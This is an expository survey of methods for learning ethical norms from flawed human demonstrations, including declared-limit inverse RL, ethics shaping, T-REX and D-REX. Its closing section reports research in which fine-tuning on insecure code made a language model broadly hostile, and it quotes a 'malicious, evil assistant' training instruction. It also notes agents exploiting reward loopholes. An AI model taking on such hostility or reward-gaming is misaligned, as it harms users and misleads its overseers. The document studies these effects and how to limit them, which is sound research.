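Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling how people make mistakes. The developer instead declares, for each demonstrator k, a limit εₖ on how far that person's conduct falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the reward functions that are consistent with every limit:

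best achievable score under r − demonstrator k's score under r ≤ εₖ, for every k

The rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1 across all situation-action pairs, which gives the limits a fixed scale. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. The method applies the same reward function to all demonstrators, so it does not cover groups with different values.

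The nurse and the teacher from the previous section show how this can work without a perfect demonstrator. Each handles one emergency correctly and guesses among three responses to the other. Suppose the two emergencies are equally common and the true reward is half a point for the right response to each. The best possible average is then 1/2. The nurse and the teacher each average 1/3, so the developer declares the shortfall of 1/6 as the limit for both.

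A false reward might be correct about falls but give its other half-point to a wrong response to a lost child. The nurse's shortfall would still be 1/6, because she guesses about children. But the teacher never gives that wrong response, so her shortfall would be 5/12, which exceeds her limit and rules out the false reward. In the same way, the nurse's conduct rules out the equivalent mistake about falls.

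Some false rewards still satisfy both limits, including one that gives nothing to the right responses and a quarter of a point to each of the four wrong ones. Kim and colleagues therefore pick, from the remaining rewards, the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms some clearly worse baseline, such as a person who acts at random. In this example, the rule selects exactly the true reward.

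They prove two general guarantees. Both concern the *gap*, which is the furthest that ideal conduct falls short under any reward still in the set. A gap of zero means that every remaining reward treats ideal conduct as optimal. The first guarantee is

gap ≤ the smallest value of ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

Here d* is the share of time that an ideal person spends on each action in each situation, d is that share for a demonstrator or a weighted average of several, and ε is the limit for that demonstrator or average. The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose Anna stops for 90% of fallen people and stopping is always right. She then differs from the ideal by 0.1 for stopping and 0.1 for walking on, which adds up to 0.2. With a limit of 0.1 for her, the gap is at most 0.3.

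The second guarantee requires that, for every seriously false reward, some demonstrator would exceed their limit if that reward were true. It can hold even when no demonstrator is close to ideal. The limits must be tight as well as correct, because a limit that is too generous rules out very few rewards.

### Where two standard methods fail

One standard method fits the noisy-choice model to everyone's data, with a lower β for less reliable people. Kim and colleagues proved that it can go badly wrong even when one demonstrator is almost perfect. Suppose she has a β of 10 and is outnumbered by people who never help, each with a β of 0.1. By their formula, 204 such people are enough for the method to rate walking on above helping by at least 0.5, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1, because the small influence of each unreliable person adds up. In the new method, these people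 have no effect if their limit is 1, because that limit rules nothing out.

The other standard method learns from rankings of demonstrations. In a shop, one person might always help, two might nearly always fetch a member of staff, and a fourth might walk past. If the developer ranks each of the first three above the fourth, two of the three comparisons favour fetching staff, so the method assigns all the reward to fetching staff. It fails here because nobody has ranked the person who helps against the two who fetch staff.

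Kim and colleagues then compared their method with the noisy-choice method on a 20-by-20 grid containing 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The table shows how far ideal conduct falls short under the inferred reward, so lower numbers are better.

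| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Noisy choice | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Noisy choice | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more relevant to ethics because no demonstrator in it was close to ideal. The new method still came close to the right answer by combining what each demonstrator knew. It used the same limit of 0.1 for everyone, so it did not need a precise figure for each person.

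They also trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of five simulated demonstrators did one of five operations correctly and got the others wrong. The model scored a correct solution higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The noisy-choice method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Who could declare the limits for ethical conduct

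These results depend on the declared limits being true. Suppose helping is right, so the person who helps 2 times out of 10 falls short by 0.8. If a developer overrates this person and declares a limit of 0.1, the method excludes every reward under which helping is worth over 0.125 more than walking on, including the true reward.

The calculation would not reveal that the limits were false, because even false limits always leave at least one possible reward. A reward that values every action equally satisfies any set of limits, since under it no demonstrator falls short.

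A true limit is not enough for this person either. A limit of 0.8 excludes nothing, so the result depends on the comparison with a baseline. Someone who acts at random helps half the time, more often than this person does, so the rule selects a reward for walking past. If the developer instead uses someone who never helps as the baseline, the same rule selects a reward for helping. The developer gets the right answer only by already having decided that never helping is worse, which is a normative assumption.

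When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the system's performance on test problems. This is practical for arithmetic because the problems have known answers. Testing ethical conduct this way would require somebody to decide first how the robot should behave in the test situations.

The demonstrators could judge their own behaviour. The shopper might say that she should have stopped, which would be evidence that she does not endorse her haste. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases and that what they say about their values can change with the order of the questions.

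An outside panel could watch the recordings instead. Its members might well agree that a particular shopper should have stopped. To declare a limit, however, they would have to score her conduct as a whole, which means deciding how much abandoning one stranger counts against an otherwise considerate shopping trip. To do that, they would already need to know much of the reward function that the method is supposed to find.

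Comparing people requires less information. Kim and colleagues show that a developer can add the fact that one demonstrator behaves better than another. If a panel says only that Anna's conduct towards fallen strangers is at least as good as Ben's, without rating either of them, this excludes every reward that favours walking past, because Anna stops more often. But the panel needs a demonstrator who behaves better than the others, and if every shopper ignores the man begging at the entrance, the recordings contain no such person.

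## Learning norms from ordinary behaviour through ethics shaping

Someone has to judge demonstrators' conduct before a developer can specify how far they fall short or which of them behaves best. Wu and Lin proposed a remedy, *ethics shaping*, that avoids this step by assuming that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to do. If nearly everyone acts the same way in some situation, the method treats that action as the right one.

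The supermarket robot then learns to shop from the ordinary reward for quick delivery, and learns how to behave on the way from records of people jogging, walking to work or wandering around a shopping district. These records should be easier to collect than demonstrations of shopping, because the developer can use whatever people happen to be doing. The people don't need to be good at the robot's task either, since the robot learns that from the reward.

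### From counts to a human policy

The developer first counts how often people took each action in each situation. Wu and Lin turn these counts into a policy with a formula that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues derived in *Policy Shaping* for a different kind of data. There, a person watches an agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong", and Δ(s, a) is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for action a in situation s. The formula is

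human π(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Here C is the probability that a label is correct. The formula assumes that each situation has exactly one right action and that the person knows which it is, so wrong labels can only be accidental mistakes.

Because recorded behaviour has no "wrong" labels, Wu and Lin count every recorded action as a "right" label and subtract the average count for that situation, so that the values of Δ add up to zero. They set C to 0.95.

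The odds of one action against another are then 19, the value of C/(1 − C), raised to the power of the difference between their counts. If two people found a fallen stranger and both stopped, the centred counts are +1 for stopping and −1 for walking on. The odds of stopping are therefore 19² = 361 to 1, so the probability of stopping under the human policy is 0.997.

### Penalties and bonuses

While the robot learns, the algorithm compares this human policy with the robot's own, which it derives from the robot's current estimates of each action's value using the noisy-choice formula. It then adds an extra reward to the ordinary one:

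| Human policy's probability for the action | Robot's probability for the action | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below a low threshold, τₙ | Higher than the human policy's | −cₙ × D |
| Above a high threshold, τₚ | Lower than the human policy's | +cₚ × D |
| Anything else | Anything else | 0 |

D is the KL divergence between the two policies, and the designer chooses the scales cₙ and cₚ. The penalty is meant for things people almost never do, such as cutting in line, and the bonus for things they almost always do, such as helping someone who is badly hurt. Wu and Lin say only that τₙ should be close to zero and τₚ should be high.

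Suppose the robot currently walks past fallen people 90% of the time, while the human policy stops for them 99.7% of the time. D is then about 5. If both scales are 10, the robot loses an extra 50 points for walking on and gains 50 for stopping. This 100-point difference outweighs the 60 points it loses by stopping for a minute.

The correction weakens as the robot improves, because D shrinks. In this example, the robot still walks past 62% of the time when the extra rewards just balance the lost minute. Raising both scales to 100 lowers that figure to about 11%. The designer no longer has to write a reward for every kind of emergency, but still has to decide how much to weight ethics against speed.

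### Three simulated tests

Wu and Lin tested the method on three simulated tasks. In every task, they generated the "human" data with a program that followed ethical rules, and they recorded no real people.

In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid to reach milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 points for the milk and loses one for each step. There are also 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. Stepping onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby, while stepping onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, but the ordinary reward covers neither. There are 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, so the robot can often comfort crying babies and avoid quiet ones without taking extra steps.

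The simulated people moved at random, except that they followed two rules with 95% probability: avoid quiet babies, and comfort a crying baby on a neighbouring square. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than without it, and took about as long to learn the route. Wu and Lin plot these results as learning curves but don't give exact figures.

The robot also comforted more babies than the simulated people did. The people reacted only to babies beside them, but the robot could plan a route past several crying babies because reinforcement learning passes the value of a reward back to earlier steps. This is an advantage over cloning, which would also have copied the people's wandering.

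In *Driving and Avoiding*, a car loses 20 points for a collision and gains half a point for driving straight. Injured cats lie in some lanes, and the simulated drivers prioritise avoiding the cats over avoiding other cars. The car trained with ethics shaping hit far fewer cats than the car trained without it, with no significant difference in collisions or total reward.

*Driving and Rescuing* replaces the cats with elderly people who have dementia and are stranded in traffic. The car rescues a person instantly by driving through their position. With shaping, it rescued many more people and had about as many collisions as without it, but its task reward was slightly lower because it changed lanes more often.

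The two driving tasks call for opposite behaviour towards a body in the road, and the car learned each from the generated records, so the method can pass on a norm that the data contains clearly. Because rule-following programs generated those records, they cannot show whether real behaviour contains such clear norms. Wu and Lin also report the best results across different settings, including the scales. A developer can find the best scales in a simulation by counting hurt babies, but would have no such ready-made score in a real shop.

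### How 51 against 49 becomes near-unanimity

Wu and Lin do not discuss how the formula for the human policy treats a nearly even split. Suppose 100 people choose between two actions, and 51 choose A and 49 choose B. The average count is 50, so the centred counts are +1 and −1, the same as when two people both stopped, and the odds are again 361 to 1. The table shows the same calculation for other counts, with C = 0.95.

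| People choosing A | People choosing B | Odds for A | Probability of B in the human policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 361 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 51 | 49 | 361 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 5,001 | 4,999 | 361 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 95 | 5 | about 10¹¹⁵ to 1 | practically 0% |

Ethics shaping therefore treats a town that is split almost evenly as nearly unanimous. If τₙ is 0.01, the robot loses points for doing what 49 people in 100 did. If those 49 people stopped for the fallen stranger, ethics shaping will penalise stopping and may reward walking on.

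The cause is a mismatch between the formula and the data. Griffith and colleagues designed the formula to infer which action is right from a teacher who labels correctly with probability C. If 100 labels from a 95% reliable teacher split 51 to 49 in favour of action A, the two extra labels would favour A by 361 to 1. But a teacher that reliable would produce a split of about 95 to 5, so the near-even split is strong evidence that the assumed reliability is wrong. Setting C to 0.51, the rate at which people actually chose A, lowers the odds to 1.08 to 1.

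Two people who choose differently may also both be right, for example when they walk round opposite sides of a display. Griffith and colleagues knew that their formula did not allow for this, so when their test games had several equally good actions, they took 10 points off all but one.

A developer could avoid the problem by using plain shares, so that 49 people out of 100 count as 49%. The thresholds would then match their descriptions. But if 70% of people stop for a fallen stranger, that falls short of "almost always", and with a τₚ of 0.9 the robot would get no bonus for stopping. Lowering τₚ to 0.6 would give the robot the bonus, but it would also turn any habit that 60% of people share into a duty.

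### When varied goals help

Many regularities in ordinary behaviour have nothing to do with ethics. If every recorded person is heading for a dairy aisle to the left of the entrance, nearly all of them will turn left, and the method will treat turning left as an obligation. Wu and Lin reply that the records must come from people with diverse goals. If the data also includes people looking for bread, the toilets or the exit, no single direction will dominate.

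With plain shares, this defence works for habits that depend on where someone is going, but it works much less well with the formula that Wu and Lin use. If 100 people turn left or right as if by the toss of a coin, the chance of an exact tie is only 8%. Otherwise, the formula favours one direction by at least 361 to 1. Recording more people makes this worse, because the typical difference between the left and right counts grows from about 10 with 100 people to about 32 with 1,000.

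The random walkers in *Grab a Milk* should have created many accidental norms of this kind, yet the robot still learned to fetch the milk. One possible reason is that the correction grows roughly in proportion to the difference between the counts. A 95-to-5 split over hurting a baby would then produce a correction about nine times as strong as a 55-to-45 split over turning left. With suitable scaling, the task reward could outweigh the accidental norm but not the real one.

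Varied goals cannot cancel out a pressure that all the goals share, such as the time it takes to stop and help, or habits that come from having a human body. Nearly everyone takes the stairs instead of the goods ramp, whatever their destination, but a robot on wheels needs the ramp.

### Rare kindness, common wrongs and the robot's own job

Even with perfect counts, the method judges how right an act is by how common it is. If one passer-by in a thousand gives a coat to a man shivering outside the shop, the human probability of that act is 0.001. With a τₙ of 0.01, the robot would lose points for giving coats more often than that, just as it would for kicking him. Conversely, if almost everyone wrongly ignores the man begging at the entrance, the robot earns a bonus for ignoring him too.

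Wu and Lin limit their method to ethical decisions that don't depend on the robot's goal, such as helping injured people or not hitting animals. This excludes many of the norms a shopper should follow, such as queueing and paying, which people wandering around a shopping district don't demonstrate. These people also rarely take milk off a shelf, so the method could penalise a robot for taking the milk it was sent to buy.

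The records also have to match the robot's situations. In *Grab a Milk*, the simulated people walked on the robot's own grid and used the same four movements. Records of a jogger in the park would not include being in the dairy aisle with three items in a basket. The developer could describe situations more generally, such as "someone is on the floor and nobody is helping", but would first have to decide which details matter ethically. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) make the related criticism that ethics shaping does not scale beyond hand-designed features.

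The method best addresses the original worry about people who are poor at the task, because the robot never copies their shopping. It also makes it easier to include many people, since records are easy to collect, but only in common situations. In a rare emergency, a single record is enough to give one person's choice a probability of 95%, so the few people who were there still decide the norm.

Wu and Lin also claim to solve the problem of norms that depend on time. They suggest keeping only recent records for each situation, so that the human policy changes when customs do. This would help the robot if a shop stopped requiring masks, but not if it had to judge whether it may leave with a carton of milk, because that depends on whether it has paid and not on what other people did recently.

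### Switching between two policies

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) also separates the task from the norms, but keeps two complete policies. One is learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other by inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations of the task by someone who obeys the norms. An *orchestrator* chooses which policy to follow at each step. An observer can therefore see when the agent is following the norm-based policy, whereas ethics shaping combines the task and the norms in one policy.

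They tested this on Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A special capsule briefly lets the player eat the ghosts for 200 points each, but the norm was not to eat them. A program generated 100 demonstrations, choosing a random action 3% of the time to imitate human error.

| Policy | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 1,676 | Not stated |
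| Norm policy | 1,269 | 0.03 |

A player who ate no ghosts could score at most 1,370, so the norm policy played well despite the errors in its data. At moderate settings, the orchestrator learned to follow the task policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, then switch to the norm policy until the ghosts were dangerous again.

The designer chooses a number λ that sets the weight of the norm. When λ was 0.215 or below, the agent ate many ghosts, and when it was above 0.22, the agent ate almost none. The agent therefore learned the norm from demonstrations, but whether it followed the norm depended on a small change in λ. The researchers also specified in advance that the number of ghosts eaten might matter. A shopping robot would have to pick the relevant feature out of everything in the shop, or rely on its designer to do so.

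Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that the norm policy is not purely moral. Its inferred reward includes a large penalty for eating ghosts, but also points for eating dots and winning. They argue that this mix of moral and practical aims leaves no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. This matters in practice because a developer who raises λ strengthens the demonstrators' style of play along with their ethics. Ethics shaping has a similar problem whenever people's practical habits pass its thresholds.

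### Asking how to combine several experts

Peschl and colleagues address disagreement more directly. Their method infers a separate reward function for each expert and combines them as a weighted sum:

combined reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The method finds the weights by showing a person pairs of trips by the agent and having them pick the better trip in each pair. It assumes that the person is more likely to prefer the trip with the higher combined reward, and it chooses the pairs whose answers should rule out the most possible weights. If one expert always helps strangers and another always mops up spills, the robot can learn a balance between them, whereas ethics shaping would keep only what the larger group does.

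In one test, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six lost people and use a fire extinguisher. The ordinary reward covered only firefighting. After 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and 25 questions, the agent saved an average of 5.76 people and scored 40 for firefighting. A method that learned only from comparisons saved almost as many people after 1,000 questions but scored 12 for firefighting.

In a second test, one expert helped people and the other cleaned floors, and both avoided breaking vases. The researchers then answered all 25 questions in favour of breaking more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because no positive mixture of two rewards that penalise breaking vases can favour breaking them.

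That protects the agent from a malicious person answering the questions, as long as every expert behaves safely. By the same logic, it would also preserve any failing that all the experts share. If both experts avoid the man begging at the entrance, no answer can teach the robot to approach him.

Programs generated the demonstrations and answers in both tests. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agent matched the intended priorities much less closely. Real people could easily be that inconsistent. The method also requires knowing which expert gave each demonstration, and one person's answers determine the final balance between priorities.

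### Tests with real people

There seem to be no published tests of ethics shaping on records of real people. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues adapted the *Grab a Milk* task to a cocktail party, where a waiter must serve guests who want something and avoid disturbing those who don't. The guests' needs change during the task, which makes it harder than the original, but a program again generated the 500 demonstrations.

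Oliveira and colleagues did use real people in their onion-sharing game, but their study did not test ethics shaping, because the players performed the agent's own task and the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning.

A more recent experiment gives a reason not to infer norms from popularity at all. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people in a game where one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. The first to cross earns a bonus, players lose points for changing speed, and both lose heavily if they collide. The researchers compared encounters that went well for the pair with those that went badly, rather than counting common actions.

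In the successful encounters, it became clear early who would cross first. One player pressed ahead while the other gave way, and the player with the better position or speed usually had priority. When the researchers gave these principles to five language models, all five coordinated better with recorded human play. In live games with people, a smaller model trained to follow the principles scored nearly four times as much as the baseline and 43% more than pairs of people.

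Ethics shaping would have counted every action as an example of good conduct, including those that led to collisions. Yang and colleagues could separate good encounters from bad ones because the game scored each one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* notes that the methods it reviews for learning social norms all need a way to judge whether the agent complies. When a customer meets a stranger in a shop, the encounter has no score, so the developer would have to decide what counts as a good outcome.

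## Filtering, weighting and replacing flawed demonstrations

Judging every recorded encounter in a shop by hand would take a lot of time, so researchers have looked for ways to repair a flawed dataset with as few human judgments as possible, or to do without human demonstrations.

### Scoring part of the data

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask people to give *confidence scores* to a small part of the data. The first author is the Wu who proposed ethics shaping with Lin. A score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a recorded action came from someone acting optimally. Judging can be cheaper than demonstrating, because a basketball fan who plays badly can still recognise good play. The training then gives each record a weight:

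weight = score / average score

If the scores are correct, the weighted records contain the same mix of actions as recordings of optimal behaviour would.

Suppose a developer has 100 recordings of each of two situations, and that responding is right in both. In the first, 60 shoppers stop for a fallen person and 40 walk on. In the second, 5 shoppers speak to the man begging at the entrance and 95 ignore him. The table shows how often a robot would respond if it sampled its actions from the weighted recordings.

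| Situation | Score for responding | Score for ignoring | Robot responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen person | 0.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Man begging | 0.9 | 0.1 | 32% |
| Man begging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 84% |
| Man begging | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6% |

Scores can therefore correct a shared error, which a majority vote cannot. But in the last row, the scorer also thinks shoppers should ignore the man, and the robot responds to him even less often than the shoppers did.

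Wu and colleagues tested two versions on simulated movement tasks. About a third of the data came from an optimal policy and the rest from two partly trained ones, and only 20% of the records had scores. The first version predicts the missing scores and then applies the weights. The second trains the robot so that its behaviour, mixed with the low-scoring records, resembles the whole dataset. The second version learned more slowly but performed better, and came close to optimal in four tasks.

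A program trained to tell the policies apart supplied the scores in place of human judges. Both versions still worked well when the researchers added random errors to the scores. This suggests that the methods can tolerate occasional mistakes by judges, but not that they can tolerate a bias all the judges share. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023), which later compared such methods, had no scores, so it derived them from the demonstrators' true rewards, which a developer trying to teach ethics does not have.

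### Written comments and marked mistakes

A robot cannot tell from a score of 0.1 what the shopper should have done instead. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each recorded action a written comment on how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how to correct the movement. A small language model learns to predict these comments from the situation and the action. The robot then learns from a few expert recordings, with a penalty whenever its own action makes the model less likely to predict the comment on the expert's action.

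In a task where a robot arm pushes two blocks to their targets, this raised the success rate of cloning from 34% to 47%. Reducing the comments to a single number gave a rate of only 39%, so the extra detail seems to have helped.

A program wrote the comments by following rules the researchers had set for each task, using facts such as the gripper's distance from an object. The researchers also had OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, write comments for a task that involved putting a lid on a box. With the rule-based comments, cloning succeeded 80% of the time. With o4-mini's comments, it succeeded 55% of the time, no better than when the rule-based comments were shuffled at random. Using a larger language model to learn the comments recovered some of the loss, and newer models might write better comments. Ethics, however, has no equivalent of the gripper's distance to check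 comments against.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less information. People who control robots often fumble and try again, and an annotator marks the moment when they start to correct the mistake. From these marks and a record of which attempts succeeded, a model learns to treat progress as falling before that moment and rising after it. Cloning then gives less weight to the parts where progress falls. With 30 annotated recordings for each of four tasks, including folding a towel and opening a drawer, average success rose from 41% to 80%, compared with 63% for a method based on steady progress.

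This could work well for a shopper who walks past a fallen person, hesitates and turns back. The training would give less weight to the walking past but keep the turning back, which the robot needs to learn in case it makes the same mistake. The judgment that she had done wrong would also come from the shopper herself. But if a shopper never turns back, the annotator has nothing to mark, and if she gets her groceries, the method counts her whole trip as steady progress.

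### Ranking whole trips

Comparing two trips is easier than scoring every action. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such comparisons in a method called T-REX. It looks for a reward function that gives a higher total to the better trip in each pair, using the formula

probability that trip B is better than trip A = exp(total reward of B) / (exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B))

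An agent then learns by trial and error to maximise the learned reward. Because this reward is based on what makes some demonstrations better than others, the agent can learn to outperform the best one. T-REX learned eight Atari games from 12 ranked demonstrations each, all played by partly trained agents. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled the best score in four.

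Those rankings came from the true game scores. When the researchers paid online workers to compare videos instead, the workers' majority choice was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using the workers' comparisons, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Ethical comparisons may be harder, since the workers at least knew the purpose of each game.

Going beyond the demonstrations also has risks. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games that neither side clearly won, probably because the better demonstrations had lasted longer. Suppose a panel ranks a shopper who spends a minute with a fallen person above one who spends 30 seconds, and ranks both above one who walks past. A reward of one point per second spent with the person fits all these rankings, which don't show when staying longer stops being better. A robot that maximises this reward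 will stay by the person's side for as long as it can, even after an ambulance crew arrives.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and then makes that policy act at random some of the time. It assumes that more randomness means worse behaviour, so it ranks the least random results highest. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although in the game Q*bert it did so by exploiting a known loophole.

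They also proved that a learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrators if

demonstrators' shortfall > policy error + 2 × largest reward error / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step of delay, and the policy error measures how far the learned behaviour is from optimal behaviour. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total discounted reward can reach 100. With a reward error of 0.01, the shortfall must then be more than 2, even if there is no policy error. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, as long as the learned reward is accurate.

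In ethics, randomness may not make behaviour worse. Suppose a clone of Ben can either stop for a fallen person or walk on. It stops 30% of the time, but if it acts at random half the time, it stops 40% of the time. D-REX would rank the noisier, more helpful behaviour lower and learn that stopping is bad. With a clone of Anna, who stops 90% of the time, it would learn the opposite. In a real shop, random movements would rarely amount to helping anyone, so D-REX might correctly learn that stopping is good even from Ben's clone. But random movements would rarely amount to jumping a queue either, so if people jump queues on purpose, D-REX could learn that queue-jumping is good.

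### Estimating skill from differences between people

Some methods need only a record of who did what. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend the noisy-choice model so that each demonstrator i has a consistency βᵢ and a personal bias bᵢ:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a))

The value Qᵢ comes from the reward r + bᵢ, where r is the true reward shared by all demonstrators. The method, IRLEED, estimates r together with each demonstrator's β and b.

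"Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" (IRLEED) proves that, under its model of demonstrators, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on pooled data only matches the average demonstrator when everyone contributes equally. In a simulated grid world, IRLEED did 30% better than the ordinary method on average. When the researchers combined recordings of human players with those of a trained agent in Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910, compared with 755 for a standard method.

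The researchers give no guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward. If we add some amount to r and subtract it from every demonstrator's bias, the model predicts the same behaviour. In practice, they discourage large biases, which pulls r towards what the demonstrators have in common.

Suppose everyone is equally consistent, with β = 1. By the noisy-choice formula, Anna acts as if stopping were worth log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 more than walking on. For Ben, the difference is log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The shared reward that minimises the squared biases is the average of these values, so it favours stopping if more than 28% of demonstrators are like Anna. The threshold was one-third under the most-likely-action rule, so the improvement is small. If nearly everyone ignores the man begging at the entrance, their haste or embarrassment becomes part of the shared reward.

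In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that all demonstrators mix the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in different proportions. Their method learns to predict which demonstrator produced each record. If certain actions come mostly from some people and other actions from the rest, the method can separate two kinds of behaviour and estimate each person's mix. The agent then practises, using the estimated quality of its actions as its reward.

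Tests of the method used six simulated demonstrators. Even when only about 10% of the data was optimal, the method scored 5,932 on a simulated four-legged robot, while the best competing method that also received no quality labels scored 1,473.

But the method can label the bad behaviour as good, which is the mirror-image problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Pan and colleagues solve it by asking an expert to check a few of the labels. They used five questions in the main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

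In a shop, the two kinds of behaviour might turn out to be hurried and unhurried shopping. If the expert's one answer is that stopping for a fallen person is good, the method may also label lingering in front of the biscuits as good.

### Quality against breadth

A simpler fix is to use only the best demonstrators' data. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator with 300 by six operators of varying skill. The task was to place a square nut on a rod. Plain behavioural cloning succeeded 79% of the time with the single operator's data and 53% with the six operators' data.

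The gap narrowed to 84% against 78% with a model that also used what had happened in the preceding moments. When the researchers added 100 demonstrations by the two worst of the six operators to 100 by the two best, success fell from 59% to 47% with plain cloning but rose from 66% to 73% with the other model. A developer who discards the weaker demonstrators may therefore lose useful data.

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, filter individual actions instead of people. They start with a policy trained on one operator's data. In situations familiar to this policy, the filter removes new actions that differ too much from what the policy would do. In unfamiliar situations, it keeps everything. On the square-nut task, adding one poorly matched operator's demonstrations cut the success rate from 39% to 27%, and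 filtering them raised it to 37%.

Gandhi and colleagues point out that two people can demonstrate a task differently because one is worse at it or because they use different but equally good methods. Their filter removes both kinds of difference. This does little harm when the task is to put a nut on a peg, since nobody minds which way the robot reaches for the nut.

Now suppose 90 of 100 shoppers belong to a majority whose custom is to take a fallen person's arm at once, and 10 belong to a minority whose custom is to ask before touching. One in ten people in each group fails to help. The recordings then show 81 shoppers taking the person's arm, 9 asking first and 10 walking past.

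A filter that compares everyone with a typical majority shopper removes both the people who walked past and the people who asked before helping. A robot trained on the remaining demonstrations always helps but never asks before touching anyone. Filtering by how common each action is does no better, because any cut-off that removes the 10 people who walked past also removes the 9 who asked. Removing only those who walked past requires someone to recognise that walking past is a failure and asking is a courtesy.

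Penalising unusual actions would make this worse. Bu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, found that penalising noisy actions in robot manipulation matched human intent better than filtering them out. But if a method mistook the minority's custom for noise, the penalty would teach the robot to avoid asking.

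### The judgment that someone has to supply

All these repairs rely on an ethical judgment that the data does not contain. Somebody has to give the scores, rank the trips, choose the trusted operator or answer the one question that separates good behaviour from bad. Even D-REX, which needs no such input, relies on the assumption that people's deliberate actions are better than random ones. The limits that Kim and colleagues declare for each demonstrator, described earlier, are also such a judgment.

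The repairs save work because one person can judge recordings of thousands of shoppers. She may well recognise good conduct that she often fails to manage herself. But the judges can become the small, unrepresentative group that the developer was trying to avoid. If three people score the behaviour of 10,000 shoppers, the robot's training data cover how many people behave but only three people's judgements of which behaviour is right.

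### Training on a flaw while asking for it

Developers of language models can keep flawed examples and try to limit what the model learns from them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to produce the flaw during training, then remove the instruction when people use the model. In a simple test, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

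They then applied this method to the effect Betley and colleagues found, where training a model on insecure code made it hostile in unrelated conversations. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data almost eliminated this hostility. It also worked for two other datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art, music and literature.

Their explanation is that a model told to act maliciously is already more likely to produce bad code, so training on such code changes its general character less. This fits the earlier finding that training on insecure code did little wider harm when the users in the examples had asked for it for a class. An instruction of similar length that did not mention the flaw did not have this benefit.

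The protection has limits. The models still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described general malice rather than the coding habit. Some new instructions, such as "You write insecure code", could also bring back the broader hostility. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better if they bring out the flaw more strongly before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many instructions don't bring it out at all, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests.

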